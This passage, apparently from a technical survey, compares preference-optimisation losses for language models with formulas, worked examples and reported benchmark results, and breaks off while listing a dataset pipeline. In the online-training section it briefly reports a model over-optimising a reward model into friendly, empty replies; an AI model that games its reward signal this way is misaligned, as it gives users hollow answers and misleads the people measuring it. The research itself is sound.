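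$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \max\big(0,\; q_\theta(y_l) - q_\theta(y_w)\big) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

and with more responses the hinge terms are summed over all the pairs. While the rejected response has the higher average, the gradient of the hinge is $-[\nabla_\theta q_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta q_\theta(y_l)]$, with the same weight of 1 whether the ranking is slightly wrong or badly wrong. As soon as the chosen response leads by any amount, the hinge and its gradient are zero. The other term is the ordinary SFT loss on the better response, and it keeps raising that response whatever the order.

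Both terms of the loss raised the average reward. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca scored −1.18 before this training, −1.14 after training without the hinge term, and −1.03 after training with the full loss. The reward model that gave these scores had also ranked the training responses, so the scores measure how well Alpaca learned the training signal, and only indirectly how well its responses match what people want.

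SLiC, or sequence likelihood calibration, adds a required lead. In *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^{\star}\mid x)$$

Here the log-probabilities are sums, $\delta$ is the required lead (1 in the experiments) and $y^\star$ is either a demonstration or the best-ranked of the model's own samples. The choice between these two made little difference. This version has no reference model, and the supervised term keeps the policy close to its starting point. Human raters preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter model trained this way to those from a 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of comparisons. But the SLiC summaries were a little longer, and the two models did about equally well at matched lengths.

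Guo and colleagues used a later form, which replaces log-probabilities with log-ratios and drops the supervised term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\; 1 - \beta m)$$

Its push is $\beta$ until the margin reaches $1/\beta$, and zero after that.

### IPO

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 because DPO puts no limit on the margin between two responses. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they noted that a separately trained reward model provides regularisation. DPO removes the reward model, and can end up with a policy that always gives the same answer. If annotators always prefer A to C, Bradley–Terry rewards fit those preferences perfectly only when they are infinitely far apart, and a KL penalty of any finite strength cannot offset an infinite difference in reward.

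IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of a reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mu$ is whatever distribution supplies the opponents. A win probability can't exceed 1, so, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues, it can't swamp the KL term in the way that an unbounded implicit reward can. IPO also needs no Bradley–Terry assumption, so it allows for the circular preferences which that model rules out. The resulting loss for a labelled pair is a squared error:

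$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO's push on the margin $m$ is $1/\beta - 2m$, which is positive below the target of $1/(2\beta)$, zero at the target, and negative above it. Above the target, IPO therefore lowers the probability of the chosen response and raises that of the rejected one.

A fixed target relative to the reference doesn't guarantee the right order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can have zero IPO loss and still be misordered if the reference favours the rejected response by more than the target. With a beta of 1, the target is 0.5. This is just enough to correct the order in the running example, where A finishes 1.1 times as likely as C. If C had started out twice as likely as A, it would still be 1.2 times as likely when the loss reached zero.

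### SimPO

Meng and colleagues based SimPO on a mismatch in DPO. Training adjusts probabilities relative to the reference, but when the model writes, only its own probabilities count. Their loss therefore drops the reference and scores responses by the same per-token average as RRHF:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[q_\theta(y_w) - q_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

The gradient resembles DPO's, with averages in place of sums and a shifted weight:

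$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\gamma - \beta\,[q_\theta(y_w) - q_\theta(y_l)]\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta q_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta q_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

The loss still pushes the two responses apart after the scaled gap passes the target margin $\gamma$, whereas IPO's loss pulls the gap back if it exceeds IPO's target. When the scaled gap equals $\gamma$, the sigmoid is one half, so the push is at half its maximum strength, and it weakens as the gap grows further. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the push falls to half strength when the geometric mean probability of the chosen response's tokens is 1.65 times that of the rejected response's tokens. As $\gamma$ increased, quality first improved and then got worse.

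SimPO has no term that limits drift from the starting model. Meng and colleagues still measured a low KL divergence from that model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models.

### The losses on one pair

For the pair in the running example where A is preferred to C, with a beta of 1, the margin is 0 at the start of training. The optimal policy from the derivation of DPO has a margin of 2, since the rewards of A and C differ by 2.

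| | Loss at margin 0 | Push | Loss at margin 2 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| IPO | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | −3 |
| SLiC (log-ratio form) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RRHF (hinge only) | 0.405 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SimPO with $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 1.245 | 0.71 | 0.289 | 0.25 |

Comparing the loss values across rows is not very informative, but the pushes show how the losses behave differently. At a margin of 2, DPO still pushes the margin up weakly, both hinge losses have no push, and IPO pushes the margin down strongly. RRHF's loss starts at 0.405 because it compares the raw probabilities, 0.2 and 0.3, without using the reference model. SimPO's loss starts high for the same reason.

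Real labels are noisy, and the losses also treat disagreement differently. Suppose many annotators judge this one pair and a share $p$ of them, more than half, prefer A. Minimising the average loss gives DPO a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and IPO a margin of $p - \tfrac12$, while SLiC stops at 1 regardless of $p$:

| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
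| 88% | 2 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.5 | 1 or more |

DPO and IPO thus distinguish a narrow preference from a strong one, but SLiC does not. IPO is also much more conservative than DPO at the same beta. If its opponents are drawn evenly from the three responses, IPO's optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.51 and 0.25. DPO gives the same probabilities, to two decimals, with a beta of 5. Comparing the two losses at the same beta therefore mostly compares how far their policies move.

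*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family of losses, each a convex function of beta times the margin. (The paper rescales IPO so that its target is $1/\beta$, twice the value used here.) In the paper's experiments, the losses offered similar trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference, though the best beta differed for each loss.

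Meng and colleagues, by contrast, found sizeable differences after tuning each method. They trained Mistral 7B in two ways. In the "base" setting they used a public preference dataset, and in the "instruct" setting they used pairs that the starting model had generated once, before training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval 2:

| Win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2, base | AlpacaEval 2, instruct | Arena-Hard, instruct |
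|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 18.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 18.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

SimPO leads every column, but the order of the other losses varies by benchmark. DPO is second on AlpacaEval 2 but falls behind both hinge losses on Arena-Hard. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the methods scored almost the same. These were all offline runs, so they don't show which loss is best when the pairs change during training.

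### Pairwise cringe loss

All the losses so far lower a rejected response as a whole. Lowering a token's probability frees up probability for other tokens, and nothing in those losses controls which ones receive it. It could go to rare or nonsensical words. The cringe loss, from "contrastive iterative negative generation", names a recipient. At each position $t$ of the rejected response, the training program takes the model's most likely tokens other than the rejected one (the top five in the experiments) and draws one of them in proportion to its probability. With $p_t^{+}$ for the probability of the drawn token and $p_t^{-}$ for that of the rejected token, the loss is

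$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}(y_l) = -\sum_t \log\frac{p_t^{+}}{p_t^{+} + p_t^{-}}$$

That version worked from responses labelled simply good or bad. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, extended it to pairs. They added the SFT loss on the chosen response and multiplied everything by a gate $g$, which closes as the chosen response pulls ahead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = g\,\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}(y_l)\big], \qquad g = \sigma\Big(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\Big)$$

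where $M = \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The bias $b$ sets how large a lead closes the gate, and $\tau$ sets how gradually it closes. Writing $L$ for the bracket, the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = g\,\nabla_\theta L - \frac{g(1-g)}{\tau}\,L\,\nabla_\theta M$$

One part adjusts individual tokens, and the other widens the gap between whole responses, much as DPO does. Both parts shrink once the pair is well ordered. The supervised term shrinks with them, whereas in RRHF and SLiC-HF it stays active even then.

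In the running example, with $b$ = 0 and $\tau$ = 1, the gate for A over C starts at 0.6. The token drawn to replace C is B 71% of the time, because B is the more likely alternative. The token-level part therefore mostly moves probability from C to B, although the annotator has not judged B. This is reasonable if the model's likely tokens are usually decent, but it is a weakness where the model's most likely alternative is also bad.

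Xu, Lee and colleagues tested the loss on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with about 10,000 human-labelled pairs, using a language model to compare its responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Pairwise cringe won 52.0% of comparisons and DPO 50.2%. A version whose gate switches off abruptly won only 47.8%, possibly because an abrupt gate has no gradient and so loses the sequence-level part of the update. They then generated four new responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, paired the best with the worst according to a reward model, and trained again with these pairs added. Pairwise cringe rose to 54.7% and DPO to 53.6%, so the extra round improved each method by more than the difference between them.

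The paper's best values of $\alpha$ were only 0.005 to 0.01, so the token-level penalty is a small addition to what is largely weighted supervised training. The gate settings are harder to reuse because the formula sums log-probabilities, while the printed code averages them.

### Does the hinge push rejected responses down too hard?

RRHF's hinge loss gives every misordered pair the same weight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* that this is harmful when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one. A competent model's responses are mostly fluent and sensible even when the final answer is wrong, so lowering their probability also makes a lot of good text less likely.

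They tested this on grade-school maths. For each of 1,000 questions, they generated eight worked solutions and had ChatGPT rate them. LLaMA-7B answered 20.8% of test questions correctly after plain SFT, but only 7.5% when they added the RRHF ranking loss. Accuracy fell even though the model got better at ranking solutions, scoring correct ones above incorrect ones 87% of the time, up from 69%.

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies:

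- **Smaller weight.** Multiplying the hinge by 0.1 brought accuracy back to 18.8%, which is still below plain SFT.
- **Detached negatives.** The program treats the rejected response's score as a constant, so the loss can fix a wrong order only by raising the chosen response. Accuracy rose to 25.5%.
- **A boundary.** An added term raises the rejected response again if its average log-probability falls too far below the chosen one's. They used this with their own ranking loss, and accuracy reached 26.1%. The permitted gap was 0.05, or about 5% per token.

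Like IPO, the boundary can reverse the direction of the push, and a smaller weight can't.

The experiment is good evidence that lowering the probability of rejected responses can severely damage a model, but weaker evidence against the hinge in particular. The paper's own ranking loss is smooth, and its weight shrinks as the order improves, yet it did just as badly without the boundary, at 7.0%. The rejected responses also added little once they were safe to use. Fine-tuning on good sampled solutions alone, with no ranking loss, gave 25.1%, which is within the noise of the result with detached negatives.

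Wang and colleagues extend the criticism to DPO, arguing that a small beta protects the rejected responses only by also weakening the push on the chosen ones. They did not run DPO, so their experiment does not test this claim. Unlike the losses they tested, DPO has a reference model, but that model affects the gradient only through the weight.

### What matters more when pairs are resampled

**Bounded targets.** In offline training, an unlimited margin is dangerous because the same pairs are repeated. Online training rarely repeats a pair exactly, and a response that has become unlikely seldom comes up again. This slows DPO down but gives it no stopping point, because if response A always wins, every comparison that includes A still moves the policy towards A. IPO has a stopping point, but it moves in online training because the objective rewards winning against opponents drawn from the policy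 itself. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) explains that minimising the IPO loss on online data therefore amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. At a Nash equilibrium, no other policy would do better against the current one after counting the KL penalty. The IPO-MD variant draws its opponents from a mixture of the policy and the reference, which strengthens the regularisation.

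IPO's target prevents runaway margins only if the reference stays fixed for a while. If the developer refreshes the reference at every update, every margin stays at zero, and the pushes of DPO, IPO and SLiC are the constants $\beta/2$, $1/\beta$ and $\beta$. The three losses then give updates that differ only in size, and optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients, remove most of that difference.

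Losses without a reference model have a different problem in online training, because the policy can drift and new samples drift with it. Yuan and colleagues ran RRHF with new samples every 32 updates and a reward model as annotator. The average reward rose to 0.34, compared with −1.03 for the offline run, but the model produced friendly, empty replies that thanked the user and offered more help. Adding a KL penalty to the reward, with a coefficient of 0.01, gave a more believable −0.86 and sensible text, but it required the reference model that RRHF was designed to avoid.

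SimPO may have the same weakness. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive its core, though not length normalisation or $\gamma$, which are practical additions, by repeating the derivation of DPO with a bonus for entropy (variety in the output) in place of the KL penalty. They then trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters online with that objective. At a learning rate where KL-penalised training worked well, all three over-optimised. Lower rates prevented this in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models but not in the 2.8-billion one. They argue that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards the policy for making its own responses less likely. The results come from single runs of a reinforcement learning algorithm on one summarisation task, and the study did not run SimPO itself online, but the argument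 about the missing KL penalty applies directly to SimPO.

**Vanishing gradients.** Once a pair satisfies the hinge, it contributes no gradient to the ranking loss. This matters little offline, where the pair already existed, but online it wastes the work of generating and judging the pair. Wang and colleagues found that, after SFT, the Llama models they tested already scored correct maths solutions above incorrect ones in 68% to 73% of pairs, so RRHF's hinge would have given no gradient on most of the pairs from the start. The log-ratio losses start with every margin at zero, so the model learns something from every pair.

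Zero gradients also have an advantage, because they keep the loss from widening gaps that are already wide enough. DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, and beta controls how soon it becomes negligible.

**Near-identical pairs.** As a policy improves, its samples often become less varied, and two responses to the same prompt may differ by only a few words. If they are identical, the two halves of the gradient cancel, and DPO, IPO, SimPO and the log-ratio form of SLiC make no update. The supervised terms in RRHF and SLiC-HF don't cancel, so when the target is one of the duplicated samples, they raise its probability further. Because likely responses are the ones that tend to be duplicated, this makes the policy's samples even less varied.

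Pairs that differ only slightly are harder to handle. In DPO, the gradients for the shared opening cancel, so the whole gradient comes from the first word that differs and the words after it. With a beta of 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, which requires changing the odds between two almost equal responses by a factor of about 150, even though the label may be little better than random. Under DPO or IPO, this noise would average out over many labels for the same pair, but an online loop usually collects only one.

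One answer is to avoid pairs of similar quality, as Xu, Lee and colleagues did by sampling four responses and keeping the best and the worst. Another is to change the lead that SLiC requires, $\delta$. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that $\delta$ can depend on the difference in score or rank between the two responses. The preferred response then needs only a small lead when the scores are nearly equal, and the loss makes its larger corrections on pairs where the annotator saw a clear difference.

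## Ranking losses for lists and groups of responses

Preference pipelines often sample eight or sixteen responses to a prompt, score them all, and then train on only two. Eight ranked responses contain 28 pairs and sixteen contain 120, so training on a single pair wastes most of the judgments the developer has already paid for. It ignores the middling responses and how far the best one scored above them. When an automatic checker marks answers right or wrong, the choice of pair is also arbitrary. With three correct answers out of eight, there are 15 ways to pick one correct and one wrong.

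These counts overstate the waste, because the pairs overlap. In a ranking of eight responses, the seven comparisons between neighbours imply the other 21. Still, lists are efficient to collect. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO* that a person who ranks several responses has to read the prompt only once.

### The Plackett–Luce model

Bradley–Terry covers two responses at a time. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to a ranking through a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, until one remains. At each step, a response's chance is proportional to $e^{r}$. With the $K$ responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

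$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Write $u_k$ for the implicit reward of response $k$. The normaliser cancels in every fraction, as it does in DPO, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{u_j}}$$

For two responses this is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the annotator ranks the running example A, B, C, and the implicit rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The chance of picking A first is 2.718/4.086, or 0.665. The chance of then picking B over C is 0.731. Their product, 0.486, is the probability of the whole ranking, so the loss is −ln 0.486, or 0.721. Annotators whose choices followed the model exactly would still give this order less than half the time.

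The DPO losses on the three separate pairs are 0.313, 0.313 and 0.127, with a mean of 0.251. Most of the gap between this mean and the Plackett–Luce loss of 0.721 comes from averaging, since the three losses add up to 0.753. Plackett–Luce and the sum of the pair losses also give similar updates. Plackett–Luce pushes A's implicit reward up by 0.33, B's up by 0.02 and C's down by 0.36. The sum of the pair losses pushes A's up by 0.39 and C's down by 0.39, and leaves B's unchanged.

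### LiPO: more weight at the top of the list

Liu and colleagues identify two weaknesses in these losses. Both losses use only the order of the responses, so a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 gives the same loss as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. They also force an order on responses that are practically tied.

Their alternative, LiPO-λ, comes from research on search engines. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight:

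$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a quality label between 0 and 1, the response's average chance of winning a comparison within the list, and $\tau_i$ is its rank under the current policy's implicit rewards. The weight is how much discounted cumulative gain, a standard search metric, would change if the two responses swapped places. The second factor is 0.37 for ranks one and two and 0.02 for ranks seven and eight. For the same gap in quality, a mistake at the top of the list therefore counts about 20 times as much as one at the bottom.

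If the policy already ranks A, B and C correctly, and the labels come from their Bradley–Terry win rates, the weights are 0.20 for A–C, 0.08 for A–B and 0.02 for B–C. An unweighted loss would give equal weight to A–B and B–C.

Liu and colleagues compared the losses offline, with a 770-million-parameter policy that wrote eight responses per prompt and an 11-billion-parameter model that compared them. A larger model then judged the trained policy's responses against the reference texts from the supervised data:

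| Win rate (%) | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label separately | 39.9 | 22.0 |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| DPO on all pairs, equal weights | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

The margins of error are about one point, so Plackett–Luce did no better than equally weighted pairs, and LiPO-λ's advantage on summaries is slight. The difference was bigger when human raters picked the best of three summaries. They chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, equally weighted pairs 19% and Plackett–Luce 16%. LiPO-λ was also the only loss whose results kept improving reliably as the lists grew longer.

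The experiments do not settle whether the weight works in online training. If the developer refreshes the reference model at every update, all the responses tie at an implicit reward of zero, so the positions $\tau$ that the weight uses are arbitrary.

### Noisy rankings and ranked divergences

A longer list also gives the annotator more chances to make mistakes. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, guard against them by adding a small share $\rho$ of the worst possible ranking:

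$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{worst ranking})$$

Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, but the worst is always the reverse of the policy's own order, so sorting the responses is enough to find it. In the example, the worst ranking is C, B, A, with a loss of 3.721, and setting $\rho$ to 0.05 raises the total loss from 0.721 to 0.871. With only two responses, the same $\rho$ stops the implicit reward gap from growing past 2.94, as would happen if 5% of annotators always disagreed.

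In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained offline on rankings of four responses, and its agreement with clean rankings was measured using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. With clean training data, training on single pairs gave 0.32, Plackett–Luce 0.36 and the robust loss 0.35. When every training ranking had a worse response moved to the top, the scores fell to 0.04, 0.10 and 0.15, respectively. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B with clean data, however, single pairs scored slightly higher than Plackett–Luce.

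In the online runs, a reward model ranked responses from the current policy, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. Qwen3-8B had a win rate of 25.0% when trained on two responses per prompt and 23.8% when trained on four. Setting $\rho$ to 0.05 to protect against noise raised these rates to 27.7% and 28.9%. The noise protection thus affected the win rate more than the number of responses did.

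Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, replace the Plackett–Luce model altogether. They define one distribution of responses that rank above something and another of responses that rank below something, and the training loss estimates a divergence between the two. In the version based on total variation distance, the loss for the ranking A, B, C works out as

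$$\tfrac12\Big[-\tfrac23\,\sigma(u_A) - \tfrac19\,\sigma(u_B) + \tfrac79\,\sigma(u_C)\Big]$$

The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so a response with an extreme implicit reward hardly affects the update, even if its label is wrong. Haldar and colleagues prove that the implicit rewards rank the responses in their true order at the optimum. The policy's probabilities give the same order only if beta is small enough that the reference model's probabilities don't change it.

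The Spearman correlation between the trained model's rankings and the target rankings on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.100 for DPO on pairs, 0.113 for Plackett–Luce and 0.149 for the total variation loss, after the same number of training steps. Going from pairs to lists therefore helped less than changing the kind of loss. The comparison may even overstate the benefit of lists, because DPO splits each five-way ranking into ten pairs and probably got through fewer prompts. In head-to-head comparisons with the untrained base model, models trained with the total variation loss won 81% of the time for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 55% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 57% and 49% for Plackett–Luce.

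### Losses for a good set and a bad set

An automatic checker sorts responses into a set $P$ of good ones and a set $N$ of bad ones, but doesn't rank them within each set. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares four losses for this case. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes up the implicit rewards of responses A and B when both are good, C is bad, and the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1.

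| | Loss for one prompt | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of means | $-\log\sigma(\bar u_P - \bar u_N)$ | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Multi-preference | $-\log\dfrac{\sum_{i\in P} e^{u_i}}{\sum_{i\in P\cup N} e^{u_i}}$ | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Softmax | Average over $i\in P$ of $-\log\dfrac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j}}$ | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| All-pairs | Average over $i\in P$, $j\in N$ of $-\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)$ | 0.06 | 0.13 |

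The margin of means weights all good responses equally. The multi-preference loss depends on the good responses' combined share, so it mostly promotes the one that is already ahead. All-pairs puts more weight on B, which has a smaller lead over C. The softmax loss is identical to all-pairs when there is one bad response. When there are several, it concentrates on the one with the highest implicit reward.

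These differences appear only as training moves the policy away from the reference. When every implicit reward is zero, all four losses push the good responses up equally and the bad ones down equally.

### GroupDPO

Group losses take a lot of memory. The gradient for each response depends on the others' implicit rewards, so a straightforward program has to keep the intermediate results for the whole group until it computes the gradient. Leng and colleagues avoid this as follows:

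1. Run the policy over every response without storing intermediate results, and calculate the implicit rewards.
2. Compute the derivative of the group loss with respect to each implicit reward. In the example above, the all-pairs loss gives −0.06 for A, −0.13 for B and 0.19 for C.
3. Treat these numbers as constants, multiply each response's implicit reward by its own, and add up the products. This sum is the new loss, and the program can backpropagate through it one response at a time.
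4. Update the weights, and calculate new constants for the next batch.

By the chain rule, the new loss has exactly the same gradient as the original at the current weights. It requires one extra pass through the model without gradients. Splitting the group into pairs would also save memory, but eight good and eight bad responses make 64 pairs, and each response would go through the model eight times.

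For the offline experiments, Leng and colleagues collected responses to Olmo 3's preference prompts from 16 open models, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to gpt-oss-120b. They used a reward model's scores only to split the responses into a good set (the top eight) and a bad set (the bottom eight). For the largest policy, each set had four responses. All the losses were length-normalised and included a likelihood term on good responses.

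On AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, Olmo 3 7B scored 25.2% after training on single pairs and 32.1% after all-pairs training. But the single pairs were random, with one response drawn from each set. When Leng and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, the usual practice, the result was 32.7%. The averages over all benchmarks are more favourable to groups:

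| Average score | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Fine-tuning on good responses only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| One random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| Best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

For the two Olmo models, a well-chosen pair gives more than half of the gain from using the whole group. For Gemma, none of the four group losses beats a random pair, so the paper's statement that groups consistently outperform single pairs is too strong. Gains also level off as groups get larger. On Olmo 3 7B, the all-pairs average was 50.6 with two responses on each side, 51.7 with four and 52.0 with eight.

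In the online experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base generated eight answers to each maths problem, and a checker sorted them into right and wrong. Training on random pairs gave an average of 45.7% on maths benchmarks, all-pairs gave 46.6%, and the margin of means and the multi-preference loss both gave 47.6%. Each figure is from a run's best checkpoint, chosen by its results on maths tasks, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

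### GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong answers

GRPO also learns from a whole group, and with right-or-wrong rewards it is closely related to the all-pairs loss. Suppose a share $\hat p$ of the $G$ sampled answers is correct. GRPO rescales the advantages by dividing them by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$, and $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ for the averages over correct and wrong answers. Ignoring clipping and division by length, the update direction is

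$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, g_i = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

With three correct answers out of eight, the rescaled advantages are 1.29 and −0.77, and the factor in front is 0.48. The difference between the two averages equals the average of $g_i - g_j$ over all 15 right–wrong pairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a contrastive form of GRPO, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reach similar results. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the gradients of GRPO and DPO consist of the same pairwise differences with different positive weights.

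The weights matter because DPO reduces the weight on a pair as its margin grows, and GRPO does not. If the reference model is refreshed at every update, however, DPO's weight is constant, and the gradients of all-pairs DPO and GRPO point in exactly the same direction for a given prompt.

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, argues that GRPO is fundamentally different from DPO because the weight of a pair depends on the other responses in the group. For example, in a group of four, each pair of a correct and an incorrect answer has a weight of 0.125 if two answers are correct, but 0.144 if only one is. The weights do depend on the group, but this affects how much each pair counts and not the direction of the contrast. The difference also disappears in a group of two, where there are no other responses. The advantages are then always +1 and −1, even if a reward model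 gives the responses fractional scores, so GRPO uses only which response won, as DPO does.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, tested GRPO with groups of two responses. They argue that GRPO's benefit comes from contrasting right and wrong answers, whose gradients are correlated when they come from the same model and prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes shared noise. This differs from the usual view that GRPO needs large groups to estimate the average reward accurately. In their experiments, groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen with an eighth of the generated responses and 21% of the training time.

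Small groups often give no signal on hard problems. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses gives no signal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 10%, that is 82% of groups of two, 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of sixteen. Group size also changes the relative weight of prompts. The expected update is proportional to $p(1-p)$ for groups of two and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for very large groups, so a problem with a 10% success rate counts 36% as much as one with a 50% rate in groups of two, compared with 60% in very large groups.

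### Why all-pairs training helped in one study and not in another

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried the all-pairs loss in their maths experiments and found no substantial difference from using one random pair per prompt. Adding a GRPO term made no substantial difference either, which is unsurprising if both losses update the model in nearly the same direction.

The conflict with Leng and colleagues' results is mostly about offline training. In online training, they gained only 0.9 points from all-pairs. Standard errors on a single benchmark in Lanchantin and colleagues' main results were usually above one point, so those results could easily have missed an effect that small.

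The treatment of the reference model probably matters as well. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed it along with the generator in their online and semi-online maths runs, which kept margins close to zero. When margins are near zero, a random pair gives the same update on average as the whole group but with more noise, which averages out over further updates on new samples. Leng and colleagues apparently kept the reference fixed, so their margins could grow and the weights on different pairs could diverge. Their online run also lasted only 100 steps, which left less time for the noise to average out. They started from a base model, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Llama model.

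The source of the responses is a likely cause in the offline setting. A random pair of responses from 16 very different models may contain a mediocre answer and one that is barely worse, or an excellent answer and a terrible one. Lanchantin and colleagues' responses all came from one model and differed in whether the final answer was correct, so there was less to gain from using responses beyond the pair.

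Leng and colleagues' comparison also holds the number of prompts fixed, but not the number of responses. In the offline runs with eight responses on each side, each step processed eight times as much text as a single-pair step. The added likelihood term applied to eight good responses per prompt instead of one, many presumably from stronger models. Fine-tuning on the good responses alone raised Olmo 3 7B's average by 3.7 points, so some of the gain Leng and colleagues attribute to group comparisons may come from imitating more good responses. A single-pair run with the same number of responses, spread over more steps or larger batches, would separate the two explanations.

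## How preference datasets are built and expanded

In offline runs, Leng and colleagues showed that the choice of which two responses to pair can change the result even when the loss stays the same. The developer's earlier decisions about which prompts to use, which models answer them and who judges the answers also affect the trained model.

### From a prompt to a labelled pair

The developers of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a Cantonese reasoning model, used a small pipeline with all the usual steps:

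1. **Prompts.** They reused the prompts from supervised fine-tuning. Removing repeats left 60,850.
2. **Candidates.** The fine-tuned model wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. **Judging.** Gemini 3.5 Flash scored each response on several dimensions. A formula combined these scores with the language of the model's reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer.
4. **Selection.** The highest-scoring eligible response became the chosen one, and the lowest of the other three became the rejected one.
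5. **Filtering.** The chosen response also had to have the longer final answer. If it didn't, the next-best candidate took its place. The developers dropped any pair whose scores differed by less than 1.0.

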